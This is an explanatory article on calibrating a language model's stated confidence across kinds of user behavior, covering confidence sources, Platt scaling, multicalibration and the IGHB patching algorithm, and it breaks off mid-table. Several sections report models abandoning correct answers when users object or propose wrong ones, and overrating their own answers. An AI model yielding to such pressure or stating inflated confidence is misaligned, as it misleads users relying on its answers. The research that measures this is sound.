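# Calibrating a language model's confidence across different kinds of user behavior

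## What does it mean for a model's stated confidence to be calibrated?

A large language model writes fluently whether or not what it writes is true. Many systems therefore give each answer a probability of being correct, called the *stated confidence*. This confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often the answers are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibrated confidence helps a reader decide which answers to rely on and which to check.

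The record in that definition pools everything that users type. One user might ask a bare question, another might ask the same question and add a guess, and a third might reject the first reply and ask for a better one. Confidence can match accuracy over all three together while being too low for the first user and too high for the other two. *Multicalibration* means calibration within each of many overlapping groups at once. Computer scientists first studied it for fairness between demographic groups, but the groups can also be kinds of user behavior.

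A user sends a message, perhaps after earlier turns of conversation. The model answers, the system shows a confidence between 0 and 1, and a person or program later judges the answer correct or incorrect. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) write the prompt and answer together as x, the confidence as f(x) and the verdict as Y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They leave the standard of correctness to whoever labels the data, so the confidence is a forecast of that grader's verdict. The standard can be fairly rough. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, for example, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) accepted an answer on the reading test SQuAD if it contained a reference answer or overlapped closely enough with one.

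A model's stated confidence is a forecast about the specific answer it gave, not about its general ability to solve the question. Most models pick their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, drew many answers to each trivia question from a small open model. Among questions whose single recorded answer was wrong, the share of sampled answers that were correct ranged from 0 to 1.

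### Where the number comes from

The simplest source of a confidence estimate is the model's own text. A prompt asks for an answer and a probability, and the model writes both. This is called *verbalized confidence*, and it works with any commercial model because it needs no access to the model's internals. Its quality varies a great deal. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 leading commercial models. Five scored worse than they would have by picking one of the four options at random and always stating 25%. Verbalized numbers also bunch together. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues found that three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and that they stated high confidence in wrong answers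 too.

*Token probability* comes from the machinery of text generation. A model produces text in small units called tokens and computes a probability for each one. A common score is the geometric mean of these probabilities over the answer:

score = exp( (1/T) × Σ log p(token t, given all earlier text) ), for an answer of T tokens.

This score measures how predictable the wording was, which is related to, but not the same as, correctness. The score also depends on which words are included. When Alves and Vermeersch averaged over only the answer, a correct answer outscored a wrong one 80% of the time, but this fell to 64% when they averaged over everything the model had generated, including formatting.

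A third method shows the model its finished answer and asks whether it is true or false. The score is the probability of the token "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Researchers at the AI company Anthropic named this score P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022).

The last source is a *separate calibrator*, a small model that learns from labeled examples to predict whether the language model's answer is right. Alves and Vermeersch built one with 2,305 parameters that reads the language model's internal state at the end of the answer. For closed models, whose internal states can't be accessed, they trained versions that read only the question, any accompanying passage and the answer.

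*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared all four sources on one open model, Qwen3-8B, after further training in mathematics. The figures are averages over five sets of mathematics problems. The last column is the expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Average confidence | Expected calibration error |
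|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 60.2% | 97.4% | 0.339 |
| Token probability | 63.8% | 71.7% | 0.172 |
| P(True) | 63.8% | 98.0% | 0.343 |
| Separate calibrator | 63.8% | 64.4% | 0.096 |

Accuracy differs in the first row because asking for a confidence changes the prompt, which changes some of the answers. The comparison favors the calibrator because it was trained on math problems with answers labeled right or wrong, while the other methods used no labels. Still, a variant of the calibrator had an error of 0.104 on factual questions, which were outside its training, while the other three sources all had errors above 0.5.

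### Marginal calibration and how to measure it

Ideally, f(x) would be the true probability that this particular answer is correct. Detommaso and colleagues give two reasons for not requiring this. First, once the question and answer are fixed, the answer is either right or wrong, so its probability of being correct may be just 0 or 1. Second, nobody could learn such a function without seeing every possible input. *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) relates this difficulty to the reference class problem in philosophy. A single case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and it is unclear which frequency is the probability of that case. However, anyone with enough verdicts can compute averages over sets of cases.

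Marginal calibration takes its averages over *level sets*. A level set contains all the inputs that receive the same stated confidence. The condition is

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p, for every confidence p that occurs.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. "Marginal" calibration means that this average is taken over inputs of every kind that are given the same confidence.

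Real scores take many slightly different values, so analysts usually sort answers into bins, for instance ten bins of equal width. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is then

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

The measured gap between confidence and accuracy depends on how answers are grouped into bins. Suppose 100 answers carry confidence 0.72 and 78 of them are correct, while another 100 carry 0.78 and 72 are correct. A single bin from 0.7 to 0.8 has average confidence 0.75 and accuracy 0.75, so its gap is zero. Splitting that bin at 0.75 would show a gap of 0.06 in each half.

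A confidence score can also have a low ECE and be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If a system gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, its ECE is exactly zero. Wang and colleagues warn of this case, as do Alves and Vermeersch, and some verbalized scores come close to it in practice.

The *Brier score* takes in both problems. It is the average of (f(x) − Y)² over all answers, and lower is better. Take one level set with confidence p and accuracy a. A share a of its answers contributes (1 − p)² each and the rest contribute p² each, and the sum rearranges to

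a(1 − p)² + (1 − a)p² = (a − p)² + a(1 − a).

The first term on the right is the squared calibration error. The second is the variance that remains among answers with the same confidence, because some are right and some are wrong. Averaging over level sets gives the general rule, which Detommaso and colleagues prove in an appendix:

Brier score = average squared calibration error + average remaining variance.

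The remaining variance shrinks when the answers at each confidence level are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. Because the Brier score adds this variance to the calibration error, a model can have a better Brier score than another and still be worse calibrated.

### Recalibration

A model's raw token probabilities are often badly calibrated, and the training that turns a basic text predictor into a chat assistant tends to make their calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares these probabilities in six open models before and after this training. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.158 higher on average after the training, when the models answered in a chat format.

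*Recalibration* adjusts the scores afterwards with labeled examples and leaves the language model alone. The standard method is *Platt scaling*. It takes a raw score z and returns

q = σ(a·z + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equivalently, the log-odds of the new confidence, log(q / (1 − q)), are a linear function of z. The constants a and b are the values that make the observed verdicts most probable. With only two constants to fit, a small sample can be enough. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024) describes using fewer than 100 examples. For example, suppose z is the log-odds of a verbalized confidence and the fit gives a = 0.5 and b = −0.625. A stated 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94 and becomes 0.70, while a stated 0.80 becomes 0.52.

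The correction can be very effective by the usual measure. For the calibrator of Alves and Vermeersch, Platt scaling cut ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09. The ranking of answers by confidence stayed the same, as it must whenever a is positive. The same method brought the language model's own verbalized score to an ECE of at most 0.020, but its Brier score stayed at 0.15, against 0.16 for a constant score. The raw verbalized score took only 8 distinct values over 10,705 answers, and rescaling cannot separate answers that have the same raw score.

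### Groups, and errors that cancel

Platt scaling uses only the raw score, so two answers with equal raw scores get equal confidence, even if they came from very different exchanges. Detommaso and colleagues give the example of a model that answers questions about US state capitals and also supplies citations for theorems in functional analysis. Its confidence could be systematically too low on the capitals and too high on the citations, and still be perfectly calibrated overall.

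To describe such cases, they define a *group* as a yes-or-no test on the prompt and answer, g(x) = 1 or 0. Groups may overlap, since one question can be both mathematical and at high-school level. The only requirement is that the system can run the test at the moment of use. The test may also depend on the conversation so far, and Collina and colleagues list functions of the interaction history among the possible groups.

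A *behavior group* is a group whose test concerns the form of the user's input. Everyday examples include:

- The user proposes an answer ("It's Lyon, isn't it?").
- The user has just objected to the previous reply ("No, that's wrong").
- The user claims to be sure ("I'm about 80% certain it's B").
- The message is full of typing errors.
- The user wants a single word and no explanation.
- The user repeats an earlier question in different words.

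"The user proposes a wrong answer" does not qualify, although it may well matter most for accuracy, because a system would already need to know the right answer to test for it.

In an invented example, an assistant gives 1,000 answers and attaches the same confidence, 0.70, to every one. This could happen if the model always writes "95%" and Platt scaling turns each 0.95 into 0.70, as above. The table groups the answers by whether the user proposed an answer and whether the exchange is past its first turn. The last column compares the number of correct answers with the number that a confidence of 0.70 implies.

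| Kind of exchange | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Correct answers above or below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, no answer proposed | 400 | 320 | 80% | +40 |
| First turn, user proposes an answer | 200 | 130 | 65% | −10 |
| Later turn, no answer proposed | 200 | 140 | 70% | 0 |
| Later turn, user proposes an answer | 200 | 110 | 55% | −30 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 0 |

All the answers have a stated confidence of 70%, so they form one level set. Its accuracy is exactly 70%, and ECE is zero. The 40 extra correct answers among plain first questions offset the 40 missing ones in the two rows where the user proposed an answer. Those two rows form a behavior group of 400 answers, of which 240, or 60%, are correct. A user who habitually offers a guess will see 40 errors in every 100 answers, while the stated confidence implies 30. The group of later turns also has 400 answers, with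 an accuracy of 62.5%. The 200 answers in the fourth row belong to both groups.

The Brier score barely reflects the gaps between confidence and accuracy in the four rows. It is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, all of it from the remaining variance in whether answers are correct. If the assistant instead stated 0.80, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.55 in the four rows, the average gap would drop from 0.08 to zero, but the score would fall only to 0.201. More data for Platt scaling would not help, because every answer has the same raw score and must therefore receive the same confidence, and the best single value is the 0.70 already in use.

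Cancellation of this kind also appears in measured results, at least in averages. The separate calibrator that Ni and colleagues tested looks almost perfect across the five sets of mathematics problems, with average confidence of 64.4% and accuracy of 63.8%. But its confidence was too low on the AMC 2023 problems (74.0%, against accuracy of 85.8%) and too high on the harder AIME 2025 problems (45.6%, against accuracy of 34.7%). These two gaps are about equal in size, though their exact values are uncertain because each set has 40 problems or fewer.

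## How much does user behavior disturb a model's confidence?

A user's message can disturb calibration in three ways. It can change the answer and leave the confidence alone, as when a model replaces "Paris" with the user's "Lyon" and states 80% both times. It can change the confidence and leave the answer alone. Or it can change both. For a fixed set of questions, the effect on average overconfidence is

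change in overconfidence = change in average confidence − change in accuracy.

If confidence and accuracy both drop by 15 points, average overconfidence stays the same, even though the user has talked the model out of many correct answers.

An experiment can separate these effects by holding the answer fixed and varying something else. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues vary who gave the answer, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) varies the prompt that precedes it. An experiment can also follow the same questions before and after a user's message and sort them by what happened to the answer, as *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) does. Studies of tone, paraphrase and language mostly compare averages, which cannot separate the three effects.

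Most of this evidence comes from small open models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. A few studies include commercial models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none includes a leading model of late 2026.

### Objections and proposed answers

Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, 200 short questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The model answered 59.5% correctly. Tran then continued each conversation in several versions that differed only in the user's second message, and collected a new answer and verbalized confidence each time. The last two columns are in percentage points.

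| User's second message | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 | −2.5 | −10 |
| Agrees with the answer | 2 | 8 | −3 | −10 |
| Objects, offers no alternative | 12 | 71 | −29.5 | −16 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | −38 | −14 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | −15 | −17 |
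| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 | +23.5 | −8 |
| Objects and states the correct answer | 65 | 15 | +25 | −15 |

When the user asked again, few answers changed between right and wrong, but confidence still fell by 10 points. When the user objected and gave the correct answer, accuracy rose and confidence fell, so confidence ended up 40 points lower relative to accuracy. When the user objected and gave a wrong answer, both fell by similar amounts, so the average gap between them barely changed even though 30 correct answers had become wrong.

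This model was very underconfident to begin with, averaging about 28% confidence. A bare wrong suggestion lowered its average confidence to roughly 14% and its accuracy to 21.5%. Of all these messages, this one misled the model most, but it also brought average confidence closest to accuracy.

When users propose answers, the model's accuracy across those exchanges depends partly on how knowledgeable the users are. By Tran's figures for plainly stated answers, accuracy would be 83% if users always proposed the correct answer and 21.5% if they always proposed a wrong one. If users are equally likely to be right on questions that are easy for the model and on those that are hard for it, accuracy would be about 52% when half the proposals are correct and about 71% when 80% are.

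Supplying an answer also swayed Tran's other open models, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, an objection with the correct answer repaired between 48 and 116 of 200 answers, while asking again repaired at most 11. The exact wording mattered little. Across 27 everyday paraphrases, messages that named the correct answer repaired 27.5% of answers on average, and those that named no answer repaired 2.6%. Models differed more in how well they resisted wrong suggestions. An objection with a wrong answer overturned 56 correct TriviaQA answers from Llama-3-8B but only 8 from Phi-4.

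The fall in verbalized confidence did not generalize in the same way. Among the models whose stated numbers Tran considered usable, only Qwen2.5-7B's confidence fell after all four main kinds of message, and Phi-4's rose after all four. Tran had predicted in a registered plan that verbalized confidence would rise when a user argued for a wrong answer, but on Qwen2.5-7B it fell. Nearly all the results above come from exploratory analysis done after that prediction failed, so the confidence figures are best read as a case study of one model.

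The effect also depends on the source of the confidence. Tran compared four sources on the same conversations, before and after the user objected and stated a wrong answer. One was a *probe*, a simple separate calibrator that reads the model's internal state. Tran fitted it to first-turn answers and then left it unchanged. The last two columns show how often a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one.

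| Source of the confidence | ECE before | ECE after | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.497 | 0.375 | 56% | 73% |
| Token probability | 0.230 | 0.411 | 85% | 63% |
| Probe | 0.118 | 0.260 | 85% | 65% |
| P(True) | 0.220 | 0.203 | 85% | 86% |

The probe started with the lowest error, but its error more than doubled after a single message because its training on first-turn labels did not generalize to second turns. P(True) was the most robust. When the user got the model to change a right answer to a wrong one, P(True) fell by about 0.85 on average, so it flagged most of these changes.

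The drop in ECE for verbalized confidence is not an improvement, because average confidence moved further below accuracy, from 31 points below before the objection to 34 points below afterwards. ECE can never be smaller than this gap, but it can be larger when some answers are overconfident and others underconfident. The first-turn ECE of 0.497 includes a good deal of both kinds of error, while nearly all the error after the objection was underconfidence.

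Users also supply information gradually, without objecting to anything. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) examines dialogues in which one side gives hints and the other guesses. Confidence should match accuracy at every turn and rise as the hints accumulate. Widely used confidence estimation methods had trouble meeting either requirement. Measuring calibration over whole conversations can hide such problems, so *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) defines a separate calibration error for each turn.

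### Who gave the answer

When a user proposes an answer and asks whether it is right, the model has to rate someone else's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this affects the model's confidence. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and inserted each of the four options in turn into a conversation, either as the assistant's own reply or as part of the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was in that option. Because the option was the same in both versions, its correctness was too, and only the confidence could change.

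Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the assistant's own. The table shows the difference in percentage points, averaged over six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and separately for the commercial model GPT-5.2.

| How the researchers obtained the confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +15.8 | +7.6 |
| Stated percentage | +18.1 | +11.2 |
| Scale of words from "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 | +22.2 |

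Calibration error was also higher for the assistant's version, by an average of 0.098 to 0.261 in the open models. The effect varied a lot between models. With stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without listed options, but it was usually smaller.

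The researchers call this an "ownership bias". A sycophantic model would instead be more confident in the user's answers. They suggest a simple remedy: present the model's answer as though the user had written it, then ask for a confidence. This reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it. Only one of the four options can be correct, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the totals ranged from 135% to 243% for answers attributed to the user and from 198% to 315% for answers attributed to the assistant.

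The word "ownership" calls for caution for two reasons. At least three of the four inserted options were not the one the model would have chosen, so the experiment measures the effect of attribution rather than the effect of a real earlier choice. The wording also differed slightly between versions, from "your answer" to "the answer". A suggestion also does not necessarily gain the higher confidence once the model adopts it. In Tran's experiment, P(True) fell sharply on the wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had adopted from the user.

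### The text around an unchanged answer

Kim and Kang also kept the answer fixed, but varied the prompt. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, giving 20 combinations of 734 to 1,155 questions each. Each model first gave its best guess and a probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then computed the token probability of that same guess after different prompts.

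The average token probability of the guess was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability. The average ECE was nearly the same (0.309 and 0.308), even though the token probability was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 after the full prompt.

The prompt also changed which answers scored highest. A correct answer outscored a wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the full prompt. Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores, so it could not have converted one set of scores into the other. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted under one prompt did not transfer to the other. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt, and the shift also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

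Part of the shift occurred because the models had produced their guesses under the full prompt, and a guess tends to be more probable under the prompt that produced it. The researchers also wrote the templates themselves instead of using messages from real users. But real users do ask for a short guess with no explanation, and an instruction of that kind accounted for much of the change.

Verbalized confidence depended on how a correct answer was worded. TriviaQA accepts several names or spellings for many answers. Kim and Kang supplied two correct versions of the same answer and asked for a probability for each. The dataset's standard form received 11.4 points more confidence, on average, than the first alternative on its list, about twice the 5.6-point gap between the standard form and a plausible wrong answer. The standard form was usually closer to the models' own phrasing, so a user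 who proposes a correct answer under an unusual name may get a confidence score that is too low.

### Tone and irrelevant remarks

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, placed remarks before ordinary test questions. The remarks criticized the model's earlier answers, praised them, or were nonsense, such as a report of a philosophical conversation with a toaster. All three kinds raised the model's stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option. That correlation was already weak, averaging 0.135 over individual answers in the study's main tests of 30 open models.

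Oddly, criticism and nonsense raised confidence, as praise did. Possibly any extra text raises it, whatever its tone. The result for criticism also differs from Tran's finding that objections lowered confidence in Qwen2.5-7B. But Tran's objections concerned an answer the model had just given, while these remarks referred to earlier answers that did not appear in the conversation. The models also answered each question after reading the remark, so the remark could have changed their answers as well as their confidence, and the rise in confidence does not show how much calibration suffered.

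Stated confidence could respond to a user's attitude if it expresses something other than the chance that the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) provides evidence that it does express something else. A model answered a question and stated its confidence. In a separate step, it either committed to showing that answer to a user or abstained. The model had no information about this choice when it stated its confidence.

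The first tests used two question sets and four models without step-by-step reasoning, including GPT-4o and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. In nearly every combination of model and question set, verbalized confidence predicted the model's later choice better than it predicted correctness. Verbalized confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one 51% to 68% of the time, compared with 62% to 80% for calibrated token probabilities. Kumaran then statistically removed the part of verbalized confidence that overlapped with token probability. What remained still predicted whether the model would commit to the answer, but barely predicted whether the answer was right. Four reasoning models also showed this gap between predicting commitment and predicting correctness.

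If a model's stated confidence largely reflects its readiness to stand behind an answer, praise or an objection could change it without changing the chance that the answer is correct. This remains a conjecture, because Kumaran's experiments included no praise or objections from users.

### Paraphrases and requests for a confidence

Rewording a task can change a model's answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested ten open chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, with 500 questions for each version of the prompt. On SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, accuracy differed between the best and worst of four versions by 2.8 points for Qwen-2.5-3B and 50 points for Mistral-7B. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to wording.

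However, some apparent changes come from the grader. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning on ARC-Challenge, a science exam, the average measured accuracy of five models fell from 80% to 14%. The scoring program read only the first character of each reply, which was the start of a sentence instead of an answer letter. Better scoring of the same replies raised accuracy to about 76%, and a second fix raised it to 81%. A similar fault could explain part of the differences on SST-2. It could also distort calibration measurements for each behavior group, because a grader that fails on one form of request makes the model look overconfident there.

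Sometimes a model gives no usable confidence. Under one paraphrase, Karmakar and Chatterjee could extract a number from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's confidence reports on SST-2. When the five main models did give numbers on the difficult exam MMLU-Pro, their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. This overconfidence persisted when the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

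Other experiments found more stability. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 14,267 factual questions, with four wordings of the prompt asking for an answer and a confidence. The model's Brier score stayed between about 0.33 and 0.35. Changing the scale, for instance from 0–1 to 0–100, moved ECE only from 0.38 to 0.41. Results on multiple-choice questions were mostly stable too, though in history one wording gave an ECE of 0.279 and the other four about 0.35. The model was still heavily overconfident throughout, and it answered about 62% of the factual questions incorrectly.

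In *Look It Up*, Kale (2026) ran a similar check on two stronger commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kale used two wordings, telling the model either to rate its confidence between 0 and 1 or to accompany the answer with a score between 0 and 1. Across 100 factual questions, the correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the model and whether it could search the web.

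These results are good evidence that stated confidence is not an arbitrary reaction to wording, at least in these commercial models, but they don't rule out some disturbance. Zong and colleagues compared averages, which would stay the same if rises in confidence on some questions offset falls on others. A correlation doesn't detect a uniform shift, so it would have been exactly 1 if the second wording had added 0.10 to every score. Both studies also changed only how a developer requests the confidence, and kept the user's side of the conversation the same. Their results are therefore compatible with the large effects of supplied answers in Tran's experiments and with the attribution effect that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in GPT-5.2.

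### Language

Users who write in different languages may also need different corrections. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, trained three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, then tested the models on translated versions of the same multiple-choice questions, one set in 29 languages and another in 42. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave an answer option, not a number it wrote.

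The training often raised confidence more than accuracy, even in languages unlikely to be in the training data. In Yoruba, for example, confidence rose while accuracy stayed flat. The largest average effect on the 42-language test was in Gemma2-2B, where one training set raised accuracy from 32.6% to 37.2% and ECE from 0.051 to 0.317. But Mistral-7B's calibration improved slightly on the 29-language test, where its average ECE fell from 0.150 to about 0.13 after the training.

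*Label smoothing* prevented much of the harm. It trains a model toward targets that give every option a little probability, which discourages extreme confidence. Gemma2-2B's ECE on the 42-language test was 0.044 with label smoothing and 0.317 without it, at almost the same accuracy and with no additional training data in the affected languages. These comparisons are between models before and after training, so they do not measure how confidence changes when a user switches languages mid-conversation.

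## What does multicalibration guarantee, and how is it achieved?

In the invented example, the assistant stated 0.70 for every answer and was right 70% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the user had proposed an answer. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration inside every group on a chosen list. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced it for predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. In the notation used so far, a confidence f is exactly multicalibrated for a collection of groups if

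Multicalibration guarantees that P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, g(X) = 1) = p for every group g in the collection and every confidence p that occurs in that group.

For instance, if "the user proposes an answer" is on the list, 70% of the answers that came after a user's proposal and had a confidence of 0.70 must be correct. Accuracy must likewise match confidence for every other pairing of a group with a confidence level. If the only group on the list is "everyone", the condition reduces to marginal calibration.

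The guarantee covers the listed groups but not necessarily their overlaps. Suppose a different assistant also states 0.70 every time, and its 1,000 answers divide equally among the four kinds of exchange. It is right 80% of the time on first turns without a proposal and on later turns with one, and 60% of the time on the other two kinds. Its accuracy is then exactly 70% across all exchanges, across those where the user proposes an answer, and across later turns. The constant 0.70 is multicalibrated for those three groups, but it is 10 points too low on later turns where the user proposes an answer. Adding that overlap as a fourth group would expose the error. Longer lists give stronger guarantees, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider lists that include every subset an efficient computation could pick out.

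### How much error the definition allows

Exact equality is too much to ask of a system that learns from a limited number of labeled answers. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance α, which is the same for every group:

| P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, g(X) = 1) − p | ≤ α.

The definition also exempts confidence levels that together hold at most a share α of the group's answers. The algorithm divides confidence into bins of width λ and exempts any bin that holds less than a share αλ of those answers. When α and λ are both 0.1, this threshold is 1% of the group's answers.

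Under this definition, a group with 1% of the traffic must meet the same standard as everyone together. That is demanding, because a rare group supplies few labels. Other definitions loosen the tolerance for rare groups. Collina and colleagues require

(group's share of all answers) × (ECE within the group) ≤ ε, for every group.

With ε = 0.01, the average gap between confidence and accuracy can be up to 1 percentage point across all answers, 2.5 points for a group with 40% of the answers, and 20 points for a group with 5%. For a group with 1% of the answers, the limit is 100 points, which any model meets because ECE cannot exceed 1.

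Detommaso and colleagues require the average squared calibration error within a group to be less than α divided by the group's share of the answers. With α = 0.0004, this allows a typical error (the square root of that average) of up to 2 points for everyone, 3.2 points for a group with 40% of the answers and 20 points for a group with 1%. So a system can meet either of these definitions while its confidence is badly wrong for an unusual kind of user behavior. To interpret a claim that a system is "multicalibrated", a reader needs to know the tolerance and the size of the smallest group.

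### Multiaccuracy and the trouble with overlaps

*Multiaccuracy* is a weaker condition that ignores confidence levels. It requires only that average confidence equal average accuracy within each group:

E[f(X) | g(X) = 1] = P(Y = 1 | g(X) = 1), for every group g.

Errors at different confidence levels can cancel in a group's average. Suppose 60% of answers are correct after a user's proposal, and the assistant states 0.90 for a random half of them and 0.30 for the other half. Average confidence is 0.60, which matches the group's accuracy, but an answer given with 0.90 confidence has only a 60% chance of being right. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which everyone in a group has a probability of one half and the predictor assigns 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest.

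Correcting each group independently does not achieve even multiaccuracy. In the running example, the constant 0.70 is 10 points too high for exchanges where the user proposes an answer and 7.5 points too high for later turns. Subtracting both amounts lowers the confidence to 0.525 for exchanges in both groups. Average confidence then falls to 0.5625 after proposals, where accuracy is 0.60, and to 0.575 in later turns, where accuracy is 0.625. Confidence is now too low in both groups because the exchanges they share received both corrections.

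Correcting the groups in turn works better, but each correction partly undoes the one before. Lowering the proposal group to 0.60 leaves later turns with an average of 0.65, which is 0.025 too high. Subtracting 0.025 from all later turns fixes them but lowers the proposal group to 0.5875. In this example, the remaining error halves with each correction, so repeating the corrections eventually fixes both groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm for multiaccuracy repeats such corrections until no group is off by more than the tolerance.

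Multicalibration is more complicated because each correction changes the confidence of some answers. Those answers move to a different confidence level, which changes the sets that must be checked.

### The patching algorithm

The standard method corrects one group at one confidence level at a time and rechecks everything after each correction. Each correction is called a patch. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start from a confidence of 0.5 for everyone and go through the groups and levels, patching any that are off by too much. Detommaso and colleagues start from an existing confidence score and always make the most valuable patch first. They call their version *iterative grouped histogram binning* (IGHB). It works as follows:

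1. Choose a tolerance α and round every confidence to the nearest point on the grid 0, 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1, where m is 1/α rounded up.
2. For each group and each level on the grid, find the answers that belong to both. Compute their share w of all the data, their accuracy a, and their bias a − p, where p is their current confidence.
3. For each group, add up w × (a − p)² over its levels. If no group's total exceeds α, stop.
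4. Otherwise, choose the group and level with the largest w × (a − p)², and change the confidence of those answers from p to a.
5. Round the new confidence to the grid and return to step 2.

The total in step 3 is the group's share multiplied by its average squared calibration error, so stopping there means that the definition holds.

The output is a list of patches. For a new answer, the system starts with the raw confidence and goes through the list in order. It applies a patch's correction whenever the answer belongs to that patch's group and its current confidence matches that patch's confidence level.

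Checking every group and level takes little computation when the list of groups is short. With 20 behavior groups and 11 levels, each round computes at most 220 averages. It takes much more for the enormous collections of groups that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider. They prove that finding a miscalibrated group in a large collection is in general as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, the problem of finding a rule that does slightly better than guessing on noisy data. For many kinds of rule, this problem has no known efficient solution.

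### Why the patching stops

Since patches can undo each other, the algorithm might conceivably run forever. The Brier score shows that it cannot.

Consider a patch on a share w of the answers, all with confidence p and with accuracy a. By the formula given earlier, their average squared error is (a − p)² + a(1 − a). Changing p to a removes the first term and leaves the second alone. All other answers keep their confidence, so for the data as a whole

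drop in Brier score = w × (a − p)².

This is the quantity that step 4 maximizes, so the algorithm always picks the patch that lowers the Brier score most.

If the algorithm has not stopped, some group has a total above α. That total is spread over at most m + 1 levels, so at least one level contributes more than α/(m + 1), and the chosen patch lowers the Brier score by at least that much. The Brier score starts at 1 or below and cannot fall below zero, so the algorithm can make only a limited number of patches.

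Without rounding, each patch could create a new level, and the number of levels might keep growing. Rounding can move the new confidence up to 1/(2m) away from a, which reduces the improvement by at most 1/(4m²). For α up to 0.5, every round still lowers the Brier score by at least α²/4, so the algorithm stops within 4/α² rounds, the limit that Detommaso and colleagues state. For α = 0.01, the limit is 40,000 rounds. This is a worst case, since it assumes that the Brier score could fall from 1 to 0.

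Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a similar proof, but they track the squared distance between the stated confidence and the true probabilities. Their limit on the number of patches is proportional to 1/γ, where γ is the smallest group's share of the data. The limit depends on γ because they apply the same tolerance to every group, so a tiny group can require a patch that hardly improves the overall score.

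The same argument shows that patching barely reduces overall accuracy. Only the rounding can raise the Brier score, and Detommaso and colleagues show that the final score exceeds the original by less than α. Collina and colleagues call this a do-no-harm guarantee. It applies to the Brier score over all answers, not to each kind of answer separately. The proof covers the labeled data used to make the patches, and on new answers the result depends on having enough labels to estimate each average well.

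### Six patches in the running example

The running example has three groups: everyone, "the user proposes an answer" and "later turn". All 1,000 answers start with a confidence of 0.70. The table shows the greedy patches, leaving out the rounding so that the arithmetic is exact.

| Patch | Group | Level before | Answers affected | Level after | Drop in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposes an answer | 0.70 | 400 | 0.60 | 0.0040 |
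| 2 | Everyone | 0.70 | 600 | 0.767 | 0.0027 |
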